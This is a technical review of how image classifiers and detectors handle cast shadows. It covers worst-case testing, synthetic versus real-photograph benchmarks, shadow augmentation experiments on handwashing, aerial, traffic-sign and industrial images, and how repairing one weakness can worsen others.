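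Average accuracy is the better measure when shadows fall by chance and a single error does little harm, as when a city uses photographs to count its signs. In that case, the random shadows in the test should be as dark, large and frequent as real ones. Worst-case accuracy matters when someone can choose the shadow to make the model fail, as in the traffic-sign experiments in the next section. It also matters when a single error could do serious harm and the model processes so many shadowed images that a rare bad shadow will eventually occur.

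The tester should limit the search to shadows under which a person can still read the sign, because otherwise the worst shadow is complete darkness. The repaired model also needs a new search, with the same number of attempts as the original model had. The repair is most likely to have fixed the shadows that misled the original, and other shadows may now mislead the repaired model more. The measured worst-case accuracy is still only an upper limit, since a longer search might find more failures.

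Searches can also use unlabelled photographs, by comparing a detector's output with and without the shadow. Wang made this kind of comparison with pasted objects and flagged 38,345 of 292,206 images across eight detectors. The comparison can't replace a test on labelled images, because a detector passes if it misses the sign both times.

A repair can also introduce new errors in the worst case, which *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls robustness negative flips. In a shadow test, a robustness negative flip would be a traffic sign that the original model classified correctly under every shadow in the search but the repaired model misclassifies under at least one.

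Taori and colleagues tested a natural kind of worst case with short runs of video frames that look nearly identical to people. A classifier passed a run only if it got the hardest frame right. Models trained on images altered to mislead them did 6.7 points better on one collection than their accuracy on single frames would predict. Yet the ResNet-50s trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on the hardest frames than ordinarily trained ones, because the training lowered their ordinary accuracy by more than their greater steadiness from frame to frame could make up for. A developer should therefore report worst-case accuracy as well as the fall from ordinary accuracy.

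It also helps to darken the same shadow in steps and record when the model first fails, which Dünkel and colleagues call the failure point. They tested more than 40 classifiers on generated images with 14 kinds of change, each at five strengths, and found that the models' ranking could depend on the strength. One vision transformer did better than the other networks on images with a slight painting style, but worse when the style was strong. A shadow repair could likewise help at an attenuation factor of 0.7 and do harm at 0.3, which a single average would not reveal.

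### Do synthetic tests predict results on real photographs?

Synthetic tests are easy to make and precise, but a good score on them is only useful if it predicts performance on real images. Taori and colleagues studied this by evaluating 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions altered photographs artificially, for example with noise, blur or simulated fog. Others used unaltered photographs from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a new test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet process.

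More accurate classifiers tend to do better on every test, so the researchers separated robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve to ordinary models to predict accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the standard ones. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual and predicted accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − accuracy predicted from the standard test

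They also define relative robustness as the change in accuracy on the new test after the special training. A useful method has to improve both measures.

For example, suppose that among ordinary models, each extra point of accuracy on lit signs goes with 2 extra points on shadowed signs. A repair raises accuracy from 94% to 95% on lit signs and from 70% to 77% on shadowed signs. The 7-point gain on shadowed signs is the relative robustness. If the original model lay on the trend, general improvement accounts for 2 of those points, and effective robustness is the remaining 5.

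Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For noise, blur and similar changes, the correlation between the two was 0.24, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Most special training methods gave no effective robustness on the natural tests. Training on much larger and more varied collections sometimes helped, but even the best such model only reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

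A shadow test could still be useful despite these results. ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in many small ways, whereas a shadow repair concerns one known condition. The correlation also uses an average over many synthetic changes, and the researchers say that particular synthetic changes may predict particular natural ones. Some synthetic changes, including changes in brightness, did better than others, but models trained with brightness changes still had little effective robustness on photographs from new sources.

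Newer evidence from street scenes is more favourable. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested segmentation models on photographs with 15 kinds of synthetic corruption and on ACDC, a collection of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow.

| Synthetic change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
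|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | ACDC as a whole | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did, so an effect's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The weak relationship between brightness and night results is a reason not to use a general brightness test in place of a shadow test.

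The high average correlation doesn't contradict Taori and colleagues, because Agnihotri and colleagues compare raw scores. A generally better model scores higher on both synthetic and natural tests, which raises the correlation. The Agnihotri result supports using synthetic tests to choose among very different models. But a repair usually changes general accuracy only slightly, so the developer needs to know whether the additional robustness carries over to natural tests, and raw scores can't show that. Even rankings can differ between the two kinds of test. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, three kinds of vision transformer ranked differently on natural tests than on ImageNet-C, although two of the three were each represented on ImageNet-C by a single trained network.

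Other experiments train on synthetic images and test on real ones. SAM 3 with the extra layers from Liu and colleagues, trained only on ordinary photographs and their re-lit copies, improved by 0.081 to 0.099 mIoU in each of the four ACDC conditions (at night, from 0.662 to 0.743). These gains show that the whole training procedure works on real scenes, but not how much the re-lighting contributed. Dünkel and colleagues report a gain of more than 10% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, after fine-tuning a ResNet-50 with their generated images. The repair of CLIP's weakness to written notes also worked on real photographs.

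A model's exact score on generated images may not carry over to real photographs, even when the direction of the result does. Dünkel and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs and tested it on generated rain, snow and fog. Its accuracy stayed near 95% in mild weather and fell as the weather became more severe, but it remained higher than on real photographs of bad weather. They suspect that the real photographs also differed in other ways, such as image quality and noise. A model that scores 90% on synthetic shadows may therefore do considerably worse on real ones.

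The developer can check this for these shadows, because the original, control and repaired models have all been tested on both synthetic and real images. If the models that gain most on synthetic shadows also gain most on real ones, the synthetic test is a reasonable way to try out further changes. If they don't, the developer will need the real photographs to tell whether the next repair is better.

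## Results of training on added shadows

Only a few research groups have trained a model on added shadows and then tested it on real ones, in experiments on handwashing, aerial images and industrial sites. The traffic-sign experiments used only synthetic shadows to test the repaired models. Training on added shadows usually helped, but the gains on real shadows were small, and the models often improved as much on images with little shadow.

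### Added shadows and plain darkening

In *Shadow Augmentation for Handwashing Action Recognition*, Ju and Reibman (2024) compared added shadows with simpler brightness changes and tested both on real shadows. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to classify images of handwashing into seven rubbing movements. The training dataset, Portable51, shows 51 people at a portable sink, indoors and outdoors, in moderate shadow. To add shadows during training, they darkened one of four fixed polygons in half of the images, with an attenuation factor of 0.5.

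The researchers tested the classifier on held-out images from Portable51 and on two other collections. Farm23 shows 12 new people outdoors in constant, heavy shadow. KHWD is a public collection filmed indoors with little or no shadow. The table gives accuracy averaged over three training runs.

| Change to the training images | Portable51 | Farm23 (heavy shadow) | KHWD (little shadow) |
|---|---|---|---|
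| None | 66.5% | 44.0% | 30.4% |
| Every image at half brightness | 18.1% | 15.9% | 17.4% |
| Half of the images at half brightness | 66.9% | 44.4% | 29.8% |
| Random brightness, from 25% to 100% | 67.1% | 45.7% | 32.6% |
| Shadows added to half of the images | 67.2% | 47.6% | 33.2% |

On Farm23, the added shadows raised accuracy by 3.6 points from the original 44.0%. Ju and Reibman's claim of an improvement of more than 8% is relative to that 44.0%. Random brightness changes raised accuracy by 1.7 points, so nearly half of the gain didn't require adding shadows. The other 1.9 points may come from the shadows themselves, but Ju and Reibman don't report how much the three runs differed, and 12 people are a small sample.

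Halving the brightness of every image reduced accuracy on Portable51 to 18.1%, not much better than the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven equally common movements. Ju and Reibman attribute this to overfitting, but a simpler explanation is that the network never trained on an image of normal brightness. The simple detector described in the section on training failed for the same reason. Darkening only half of the images avoided the problem but brought almost no benefit.

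Adding shadows to the training images raised accuracy on KHWD, the indoor collection, by 2.8 points, although it contains little shadow. Random brightness changes raised it by 2.2 points. Two other networks gained more from the added shadows on KHWD: a ResNet-152 improved by 10.1 points and a vision transformer by 5.8. On Farm23 they improved by 4.1 and 7.0 points. Ju and Reibman also trained a ResNet-50 on KHWD and tested it on the other two collections. The added shadows raised its accuracy by 2.7 points on both, from 28.1% to 30.8% on Portable51 and from 26.4% to 29.1% on Farm23. If the network had mainly learned to cope with shadow, Farm23 should have gained more, because its shadows are much heavier. The dark polygons used as shadows may partly act as generic augmentation, by making the network rely on more of the image than a single region.

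After training with added shadows, the first ResNet-50 was still 19.6 points less accurate on Farm23 than on Portable51, compared with 22.5 points without them. New people and new surroundings cause some of that gap. The experiment doesn't compare the same people in and out of shadow, so we can't tell how much of the gap a shadow repair could close.

### Larger gains on synthetic shadows

A test on the same kind of shadow as in training gave much better results. *Random Shadows and Highlights* fine-tuned a small classifier, EfficientNet-B0, on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. The paper then tested it on unaltered photographs and on photographs with the paper's own trapezoid shadows and highlights. In the table, each method altered half of the training images.

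| Change to the training images | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy with synthetic shadows and highlights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 37.0% |
| Random gamma correction | 60.4% | 39.7% |
| Random color and brightness changes | 59.4% | 38.8% |
| Random shadows and highlights | 59.3% | 55.1% |

Training with added shadows and highlights raised accuracy on the altered photographs by 18.1 points, compared with 1.8 points for random color and brightness changes. The random changes achieved a tenth of the gain here, compared with nearly half on the real shadows of Farm23. The two experiments differ in task and network, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the concern that a network may learn only the particular shapes a program draws.

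The researchers found a similar pattern in object detection. Training with added shadows and highlights raised a detector's mAP from 0.639 to 0.705 on altered photographs and left it at 0.751 on ordinary ones. They recommend the method for all vision systems, although they didn't test it on photographs selected for real shadows.

### How dark and how large the shadows should be

Before working with real images, Ju and Reibman used rendered hands to find out which training shadows help most. They placed a pole between the light and the hands, and varied its width and how much light it let through. They added 2,400 shadowed images for each darkness level, or 3,200 for each width, to 5,000 unshadowed ones. All the training images showed the hands at the same angle.

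They then tested each network on hands at other angles, under many different shadows, and recorded the breakdown point, the rotation at which accuracy drops below 60% or falls by more than 15% within 5 degrees. A larger angle is better, and 90 degrees means the network never broke down.

| Shadows added to the training images | Average breakdown point, positive rotation | Average breakdown point, negative rotation |
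|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 63.4° | 53.2° |
| Second lightest | 66.8° | 57.1° |
| Second darkest | 68.8° | 62.2° |
| Darkest | 69.3° | 61.8° |
| Narrowest | 68.2° | 60.2° |
| Medium width | 69.9° | 62.8° |
| Widest | 70.7° | 64.0° |

Ju and Reibman conclude that heavier and larger shadows are better for training. The figures partly support this, since the two darkest levels gave almost the same result and width made less difference than darkness. The experiment included shadows for only two of the seven movements, and the results for one of these, rubbing the thumb, hardly changed. The averages include no network trained without shadows, so they show which shadows worked better but not how much any of them helped. The test shadows also came from the same renderer as the training shadows.

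In experiments with ShadowCast, by contrast, moderately dark shadows worked slightly better than the darkest ones. Yoon and colleagues tried three ranges for the attenuation factor (0.4 to 0.7, 0.5 to 0.8, and 0.6 to 0.9) on three collections of images taken from above. Vaihingen and Potsdam show two German cities, and LoveDA covers more varied urban and rural scenes. The middle range scored highest on all three collections, 0.06 to 0.60 points of mIoU above the darkest range. A developer therefore has no good reason to prefer the darkest shadows, especially since they can make an object unrecognisable.

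### Whether realistic shadows work better

Yoon and colleagues compared ShadowCast with six other ways of adding shadows, using the same segmentation network, DeepLabV3+. They also tested two altered versions of their own method. The table gives mIoU averaged over three training runs.

| Added shadows | Vaihingen | Potsdam | LoveDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.53 | 82.95 | 43.29 |
| ShadowCast | 78.46 | 83.32 | 44.89 |
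| ShadowCast, random direction | 78.14 | 83.13 | 43.61 |
| ShadowCast, edges blurred by one pixel | 77.79 | 82.98 | 43.36 |
| RandomShadow | 78.36 | 83.15 | 43.67 |
| SynShadow | 78.18 | 83.11 | 43.58 |
| Random triangles, after Zhong and colleagues | 78.07 | 83.24 | 43.46 |
| SDAA, adapted to buildings and trees | 77.87 | 83.21 | 43.12 |
| PlasmaShadow, a mottled pattern over the whole image | 76.98 | 82.37 | 44.01 |
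| SatelliteCloudGenerator, cloud shadows | 77.44 | 82.87 | 43.28 |

ShadowCast has the highest score in each column, but on Vaihingen it leads RandomShadow by only 0.10 points, less than the 0.19 standard deviation across ShadowCast's three runs. RandomShadow draws one or two dark triangles anywhere in the image, so matching the shadows to the buildings made little difference on Vaihingen.

The comparison also favors ShadowCast because Yoon and colleagues tried 14 settings for it and kept the one that scored best on the same benchmarks, but list only one setting for each rival. On Vaihingen, RandomShadow outscored 12 of the 13 rejected settings. ShadowCast's advantage on LoveDA is more convincing, since 12 of the 13 rejected settings still outscored every rival.

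Water accounts for 58% of the total improvement on LoveDA. Its score rose by 6.50 points, while none of the other six categories gained more than 0.91. Because water often looks dark from above, the network may have learned to distinguish it from shaded ground. This would be a benefit of shadow training, but the improvement would appear in areas of water rather than in shadows.

The result for blurred edges is harder to explain. Blurring the shadow's border by one pixel removed 72% of the gain on Vaihingen and more than 90% on the other two collections. The blur makes the shadow look more natural and leaves most of the same ground dark, so it should not remove most of the gain if the gain came mainly from practice with dark ground. Yoon and colleagues mention that the blur also lightens the ground just inside the border. This may explain part of the drop, because many of the shadows are only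 a few pixels wide.

### Gains inside and outside real shadows

Yoon and colleagues also outlined the real shadows by hand in ten test images from each collection and measured mIoU separately inside and outside them.

| Collection | Region | Without ShadowCast | With ShadowCast | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaihingen | In shadow | 57.88 | 58.18 | 0.30 |
| Vaihingen | Outside shadow | 82.77 | 83.26 | 0.49 |
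| Potsdam | In shadow | 81.85 | 82.27 | 0.42 |
| Potsdam | Outside shadow | 81.50 | 82.85 | 1.35 |
| LoveDA | In shadow | 26.83 | 27.14 | 0.31 |
| LoveDA | Outside shadow | 38.86 | 39.41 | 0.55 |

The shadowed areas gained less than the lit ones in all three collections. On Vaihingen, the original model scored 24.89 points lower in shadow than outside it, and the repaired model scored 25.08 points lower, so the repair did not narrow the gap. On Potsdam, the original model did slightly better in shadow than in light, so it had no shadow weakness to repair there.

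These differences are too small to support a firm conclusion in either direction. The original model's score in the Vaihingen shadows had a standard deviation of 0.95 across three runs, about three times the gain. That figure reflects only randomness in training, and choosing a different ten images could change the result further.

Scores for buildings also rose, by 0.86 points on Vaihingen, although ShadowCast never darkens buildings. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network learned to depend less on absolute brightness, or to separate buildings better from the ground beside them. Either would be a general improvement rather than a specific fix for shadowed areas.

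For comparison, the next table shows the gain in mIoU from each generic augmentation method alone, and the further gain when Yoon and colleagues added ShadowCast to it.

| Method | Vaihingen: alone, further gain | Potsdam: alone, further gain | LoveDA: alone, further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.09, 0.46 | 1.05, 0.32 | 0.52, 2.07 |
| Random resizing | 2.51, 0.32 | 1.42, 0.13 | 1.82, 1.59 |
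| Random brightness, contrast and color | −0.20, 0.53 | −0.19, 0.37 | 3.90, 1.26 |
| ShadowCast | 0.93, – | 0.37, – | 1.60, – |

Random resizing alone helped more than ShadowCast on all three collections, although it has nothing to do with shadow. Random changes in brightness, contrast and color raised the LoveDA score more than twice as much as ShadowCast did, but slightly lowered the scores on Vaihingen and Potsdam. Adding ShadowCast to these generic methods still raised the scores further in every combination, so a developer can use them together. The further gains on Vaihingen and Potsdam were about half a point or less.

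Stronger networks also tended to benefit less. Yoon and colleagues trained ten segmentation networks on Vaihingen. The four that scored below 80 without ShadowCast gained 0.61 to 2.49 points, and the six that scored above 80 gained 0.10 to 0.67.

### Traffic signs under the worst shadow

The largest reported gains are on traffic signs, in a test of worst-case accuracy. Zhong and colleagues retrained two classifiers, one on American signs from the LISA collection and one on German signs from GTSRB. In every pass through the data, they added a random shadow to each training image. For each test sign, a program searched for a triangular shadow with an attenuation factor of 0.43 that would make the classifier mislabel it. The sign counted as correctly classified only if the program found no such shadow.

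| Classifier | Accuracy without added shadows | Signs that passed the search |
|---|---|---|
| LISA, original | 99.63% | 1.73% |
| LISA, repaired | 99.56% | 40.93% |
| GTSRB, original | 99.00% | 9.53% |
| GTSRB, repaired | 98.91% | 25.57% |

Training on random shadows gave some protection even against shadows chosen to mislead the model. On LISA, a successful search for a misleading shadow took about 850 attempts on average after the repair, up from 91 before. The search still succeeded for 59% of the LISA signs and 74% of the GTSRB signs. A random shadow is rarely the worst one for a given sign, so the training images contain few of the cases that matter in this test. Zhong and colleagues considered searching for the worst shadow for every training image but rejected this as too slow.

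Accuracy on signs without added shadows fell by less than 0.1 points, even though every training image had a shadow. This is probably because each shadow left the rest of the image at its normal brightness.

The test has a serious gap for a developer who wants to repair a weakness on real shadowed signs, because Zhong and colleagues removed every image in which the sign was already dark (average lightness below 120 on a scale from 0 to 255). Those images would include many of the signs in real shadow. The researchers also showed that a real shadow from a piece of cardboard misled one of the original classifiers in all 220 frames of an outdoor video, but they tested the repaired classifiers only on synthetic shadows. They also don't report accuracy under random shadows, which would be more relevant when nobody is trying to cause an error.

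How much the training helps depends on how dark the test shadow is. *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (Wang, Mayor and colleagues, 2022) reports results on GTSRB for Zhong and colleagues' repair and for the paper's own method.

| Attenuation factor of the test shadow | Original | Trained on random shadows | With an added edge map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.63% | 15.89% | 75.41% |
| 0.43 | 9.53% | 28.38% | 78.02% |
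| 0.70 | 33.27% | 55.30% | 85.46% |

The middle figure for training on random shadows is 28.38%, while Zhong and colleagues published 25.57%, so the score of this repair is uncertain by a few points.

In the last column, the network receives an edge map as a fourth input channel, in addition to red, green and blue. Wang and colleagues reason that people recognise signs by their borders and symbols, which usually remain visible in shadow. In their saliency maps, the original network responded to the inside of the sign but not necessarily to its text or border. The edge map emphasises these features. Accuracy without added shadows was about 98%, roughly one point lower than before.

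The improvement could have causes other than the edge map. Wang and colleagues also trained on rotated, shifted and slanted copies of the signs, and their procedure made the training set four times as large. They used the same test images as Zhong and colleagues, so their test also lacked dark signs. They describe their method as a starting point and consider its scores too low for use on the road.

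A later study also suggests that network design matters. *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations* (Khan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested sign classifiers with synthetic shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions. Networks with spatial transformers, which learn to move, rotate or rescale the image inside the network, were the most robust, particularly to changes in light. A developer whose model has stopped improving could therefore try a different network design as well as more images.

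### More correct detections and more false alarms

A shadow can also cause errors when no object lies in it. In *Industrial Scene Change Detection using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Atghaei, Rahnama and colleagues (2022) trained a network to compare two photographs from a fixed camera, taken for example at the start and end of a work shift. The network should mark objects that someone has added or removed, such as a missing fire extinguisher, and ignore shadows that have moved. The researchers therefore added shadow patterns to the training images without labelling the shadows as changes.

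They tested the network on 308 real pairs of photographs, 152 of them with shadows. With the added shadows, recall rose from 0.47 to 0.67, but precision fell from 0.68 to 0.61. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

By this formula, F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.64. The paper's table gives 0.55 and 0.61, but its text reports a 15% increase, which matches the recalculated values.

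In a set of photographs with 100 real changes, the original network would find 47 of them and raise about 22 false alarms. The repaired network would find 67 and raise about 43 false alarms. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the network is used. Atghaei and colleagues argue that finding real changes (recall) matters more where a missed object could be dangerous, such as near explosives, and that avoiding false alarms (precision) matters more where the aim is only to keep a site tidy.

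Training on added shadows lowered the network's precision, which is surprising. Atghaei and colleagues worried that the network would mistake shadows for changed objects, so training it to ignore shadows should have reduced false alarms and raised precision. A network can raise its recall and lower its precision simply by reporting changes it is less sure of. That doesn't explain the whole result, because the researchers also compared the networks over a range of confidence thresholds, and the one trained with shadows did better overall.

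The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the shadows, because the training set without them also lacked the images with different lighting. The researchers had separate test sets with and without shadow but published only combined scores for this comparison. The full system's scores also vary between experiments, so some of the differences reported for shadow training may come from other settings or from chance. In a comparison with other methods, the system had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.61.

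### Darkened photographs and real darkness

Darkening the whole image imitates night or poor lighting better than it imitates a cast shadow. In *Enhancing object detection robustness*, Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues (2023) tested whether training on darkened images carries over to real photographs taken in poor light. They retrained four detectors on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, after darkening 20%, 50% or 70% of the training images, and tested them on ExDark, a collection of real low-light photographs. The table shows mAP for the original detectors and for those trained with 70% of the images darkened.

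| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, retrained | ExDark, original | ExDark, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR with ResNet-101 | 73.56 | 77.92 | 51.85 | 76.47 |
| DETR with ResNet-50 | 62.37 | 67.58 | 48.28 | 66.89 |
| YOLOv4 | 71.49 | 72.45 | 49.48 | 62.45 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.52 | 69.51 | 32.45 | 56.73 |

On ExDark, the detectors gained between 13 and 25 points, and each increase in the share of darkened images raised their scores. The handwashing classifier gained almost nothing on real shadows when Ju and Reibman darkened half of its training images. One likely reason for the difference is that many ExDark photographs are dim throughout, while a cast shadow leaves bright and dark areas side by side.

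But the darkening may not have caused the whole gain. The original scores match those Premakumara and colleagues give for the pretrained detectors, so the comparison doesn't seem to include a detector trained for equally long on unaltered photographs. Scores on ordinary COCO photographs also rose by 1 to 5 points. Darkening the training images would not normally have this effect, but extra training might.

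The size of the gain is also hard to reconcile with another test. When they reduced the brightness of COCO photographs to a fifth, the original detectors lost only 3 to 5 points. The same detectors scored 14 to 32 points lower on ExDark than on COCO, so most of that gap must have come from something other than low brightness, such as camera noise, low contrast or different objects. Yet training on darkened photographs appears to have closed more than half of the gap for all four detectors.

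### Vision-language models

Many newer systems use vision-language models instead of a classifier with fixed categories. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains such a model on added shadows and then tests how well it recognises shadowed objects.

*When Lighting Deceives* (2025) examines how changes in lighting affect these models, and *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) tests light patterns both in digital images and in real scenes. Both studies concern lighting in general, so their results can't replace a test on cast shadows.

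*Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tests reasoning about cast shadows rather than recognition. The researchers made two altered versions of each real photograph, one with the shadow removed and one with a shadow pointing the wrong way. They asked 19 open models and several commercial ones which way a visible shadow points, where a missing shadow should fall, and whether a shadow fits the scene. The models identified the direction of a visible shadow well above chance, and larger models did better. They were weak at placing a missing shadow and no better than guessing at judging whether a shadow fitted the scene.

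That last result matters for making training images because SafeFix and similar methods use a vision-language model to filter them. The model may be able to confirm that a sign is still a stop sign, but a developer can't rely on it to discard images whose shadows point the wrong way. The researchers found that combining the vision-language model with an image generator helped it detect these shadows, so a filter might use the same combination.

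## When repairing one weakness worsens others

A repair can make a model worse on other images through forgetting or interference. Forgetting, described in the section on training, happens when the new training data leave out the images that taught the model an old skill. Mixing those images back in often prevents it. Interference persists even when all the old images stay in the training set, because the weights that suit the new images are worse for some others.

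The simple detector from that section reports a sign if an edge's contrast times a weight *w* exceeds 10. Keeping old images of cracks in the training set worked there because some values of *w* classified both the shadowed sign and the crack correctly. If the crack has a contrast of 19 instead of 12, *w* has to be below 0.53 to avoid a false alarm but above 0.56 to find the sign. No value satisfies both conditions, so the detector gets one of the two wrong however many old images it trains on. It would need a second feature, such as the shape of the edge.

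A developer can test for interference by training two networks from random weights, one on the old images and one on the old and new images together. Neither network can lose a skill learned earlier, so if the second does consistently worse in rain over several training runs, the cause is interference. The experiments below are mostly from 2018 to 2022. None added cast shadows, but they measured side effects in many more conditions than the shadow experiments did.

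### Training on one distortion and testing on another

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car and chair. Each network trained on images with one kind of distortion, such as blur, low contrast or noise. It did better than people on that distortion, but the training helped slightly with a few other distortions and made performance worse on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored close to chance even on uniform noise, a similar distortion that changes every pixel by a random amount.

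Most of this is a failure to transfer rather than damage, because the network trained on ordinary photographs also scored close to chance on both kinds of noise. The specialised networks saw few or no ordinary photographs, so missing data could explain some of the harm.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, provide clearer evidence of interference. They trained networks on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, adding random noise that varied in strength from zero upward, so the networks also saw nearly clean images. They then measured accuracy on 15 synthetic distortions. The last column of the table shows results for AutoAugment, a generic method that applies a varied mixture of transformations. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because the test included them.

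| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 78.3% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 85.6% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 89.8% | 70.7% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
| Average of all 15 distortions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 86.1% |

Training with noise raised average accuracy by 5.6 points but lowered it by 18 points in fog and by 25 points at low contrast. A developer who looked only at the average would call this a successful repair. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as consistently improving robustness to such distortions, which can be true on average even when accuracy falls under individual conditions.

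The same trade-off appeared with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 44.9% to 69.6% on images with Gaussian noise, but fell from 57.2% to 47.4% on foggy images and from 44.5% to 35.8% on low-contrast images.

Neither CIFAR-10 network had trained on fog. The ordinary network's accuracy in fog was a by-product of learning from clear images, and the training loss did not penalise errors in fog. Keeping the old data during a shadow repair has the same limit, because it penalises new errors only in conditions that the old data contain.

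### Why training on noise can hurt in fog

Yin and colleagues explain the result in terms of spatial frequency. High frequencies carry fine detail, such as the texture of fur, and low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark. Random noise makes fine detail unreliable, so the network learns to ignore it and rely on the broad areas. Fog and low contrast mainly alter those areas, and the network no longer uses the detail that would have helped.

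A network can use the fine detail even when people can barely see it. In one test, the researchers removed everything else from ImageNet photographs, and a network trained on the remaining detail still classified more than half of the test images correctly.

Two experiments tested the explanation. In the first, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the noise-trained one on images with noise limited to the lowest frequencies. The second trained a network only on smoothed images, with no noise added. Its accuracy was 81.9% in fog and 69.2% at low contrast, compared with 90.0% and 82.3% for the ordinary network. Removing fine detail was therefore enough to cause part of the damage.

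A third experiment didn't fit with the first two. The researchers trained a network on "fog noise", a random pattern with the same mix of frequencies as the fog in the test but without its smooth structure. Accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. A synthetic shadow could likewise match the average darkness of real shadows and still be poor training material.

The side effects of noise training may also differ between models. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to depend on its training data, training method and design.

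Distortions can be compared by their distance in a feature space as well as by their frequency. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun (2021) represented augmentations and test distortions as points in such a space. Networks tended to perform better on distortions closer to the augmentations used in training. Recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on distortions unlike those in the standard benchmark. These results explain why a repair may not help in other conditions, but they don't explain why it would make performance worse there.

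### Side effects across sixteen factors

In *ImageNet-X* (2022), Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues looked for side effects in real photographs. For each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, an annotator compared the photograph with three typical ones of the same category and marked how it differed. The form listed 16 factors, including pose, background, texture, partial blocking by another object, and darker or brighter lighting. The researchers then examined about 2,200 models.

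Augmentation often affected robustness to factors it was not meant to target. Random changes in color made models more robust to differences in color and brightness but less robust to pose. Random cropping helped with pose and partial views, as intended, but also affected how models handled pattern, background and texture.

A model can appear less robust to a factor without making more errors on photographs with that factor. This is because the researchers measure robustness by an error ratio, which divides the error rate on those photographs by the error rate on all photographs. Suppose a model gets 20% of all photographs wrong and 16% of those with an unusual pose, which gives a ratio of 0.80. If a color augmentation lowers the overall error to 18% and leaves the error on unusual poses at 16%, the ratio rises to 0.89, and the model looks less robust to pose. A developer should therefore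 check the underlying error rates.

A developer repairing a shadow weakness can still use the annotations to compare the original and repaired models on each factor without collecting new photographs. The factor for darker lighting can't replace a shadow test, since it also covers photographs that are dim throughout.

### Removing one cue and exposing another

A model may use several misleading cues at once, and a repair aimed at one can leave it more vulnerable to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) named the problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

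UrbanCars is a collection of composite images in which a classifier has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car stands in front of a city or country background with another object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the images. The table shows how many points of accuracy a classifier loses when the background, the object or both don't match. Group DRO is a training method that gives more weight to the group of images with the highest loss, and it needs labels for the background and the object.

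| Training method | Accuracy on the usual mix | Loss, unusual background | Loss, unusual object | Loss, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

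Using only the background labels reduced the loss from unusual backgrounds to 4.2 points but more than doubled the loss from unusual objects. Accuracy fell from 86.4% to 69.1% on images with an unusual object, and rose from 28.4% to 39.5% on images with both cues unusual, the group with the lowest accuracy before the repair.

Li and colleagues describe this as the classifier relying more on the remaining cue. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, shows that the same pattern can arise without an increase in that reliance. Suppose a classifier adds up three pieces of evidence. The object contributes 2 points toward the correct answer. The background is worth 1.5 points and a watermark 2.5, and each counts toward the correct answer if it matches that answer and against it if it doesn't.

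| Image | Score before the repair | Score after removing the background's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Only the watermark misleads | 2 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 1, correct | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, wrong |
| Both cues mislead | 2 − 1.5 − 2.5 = −2, wrong | 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, wrong |

The watermark's influence is 2.5 points throughout. After the repair, the model gets the first image wrong because the background no longer helps outweigh the watermark. The second image's score moves closer to correct. Alavi proves for a simplified linear model that dealing with another cue can never reduce the worst group's accuracy, although it can reduce the accuracy of other groups.

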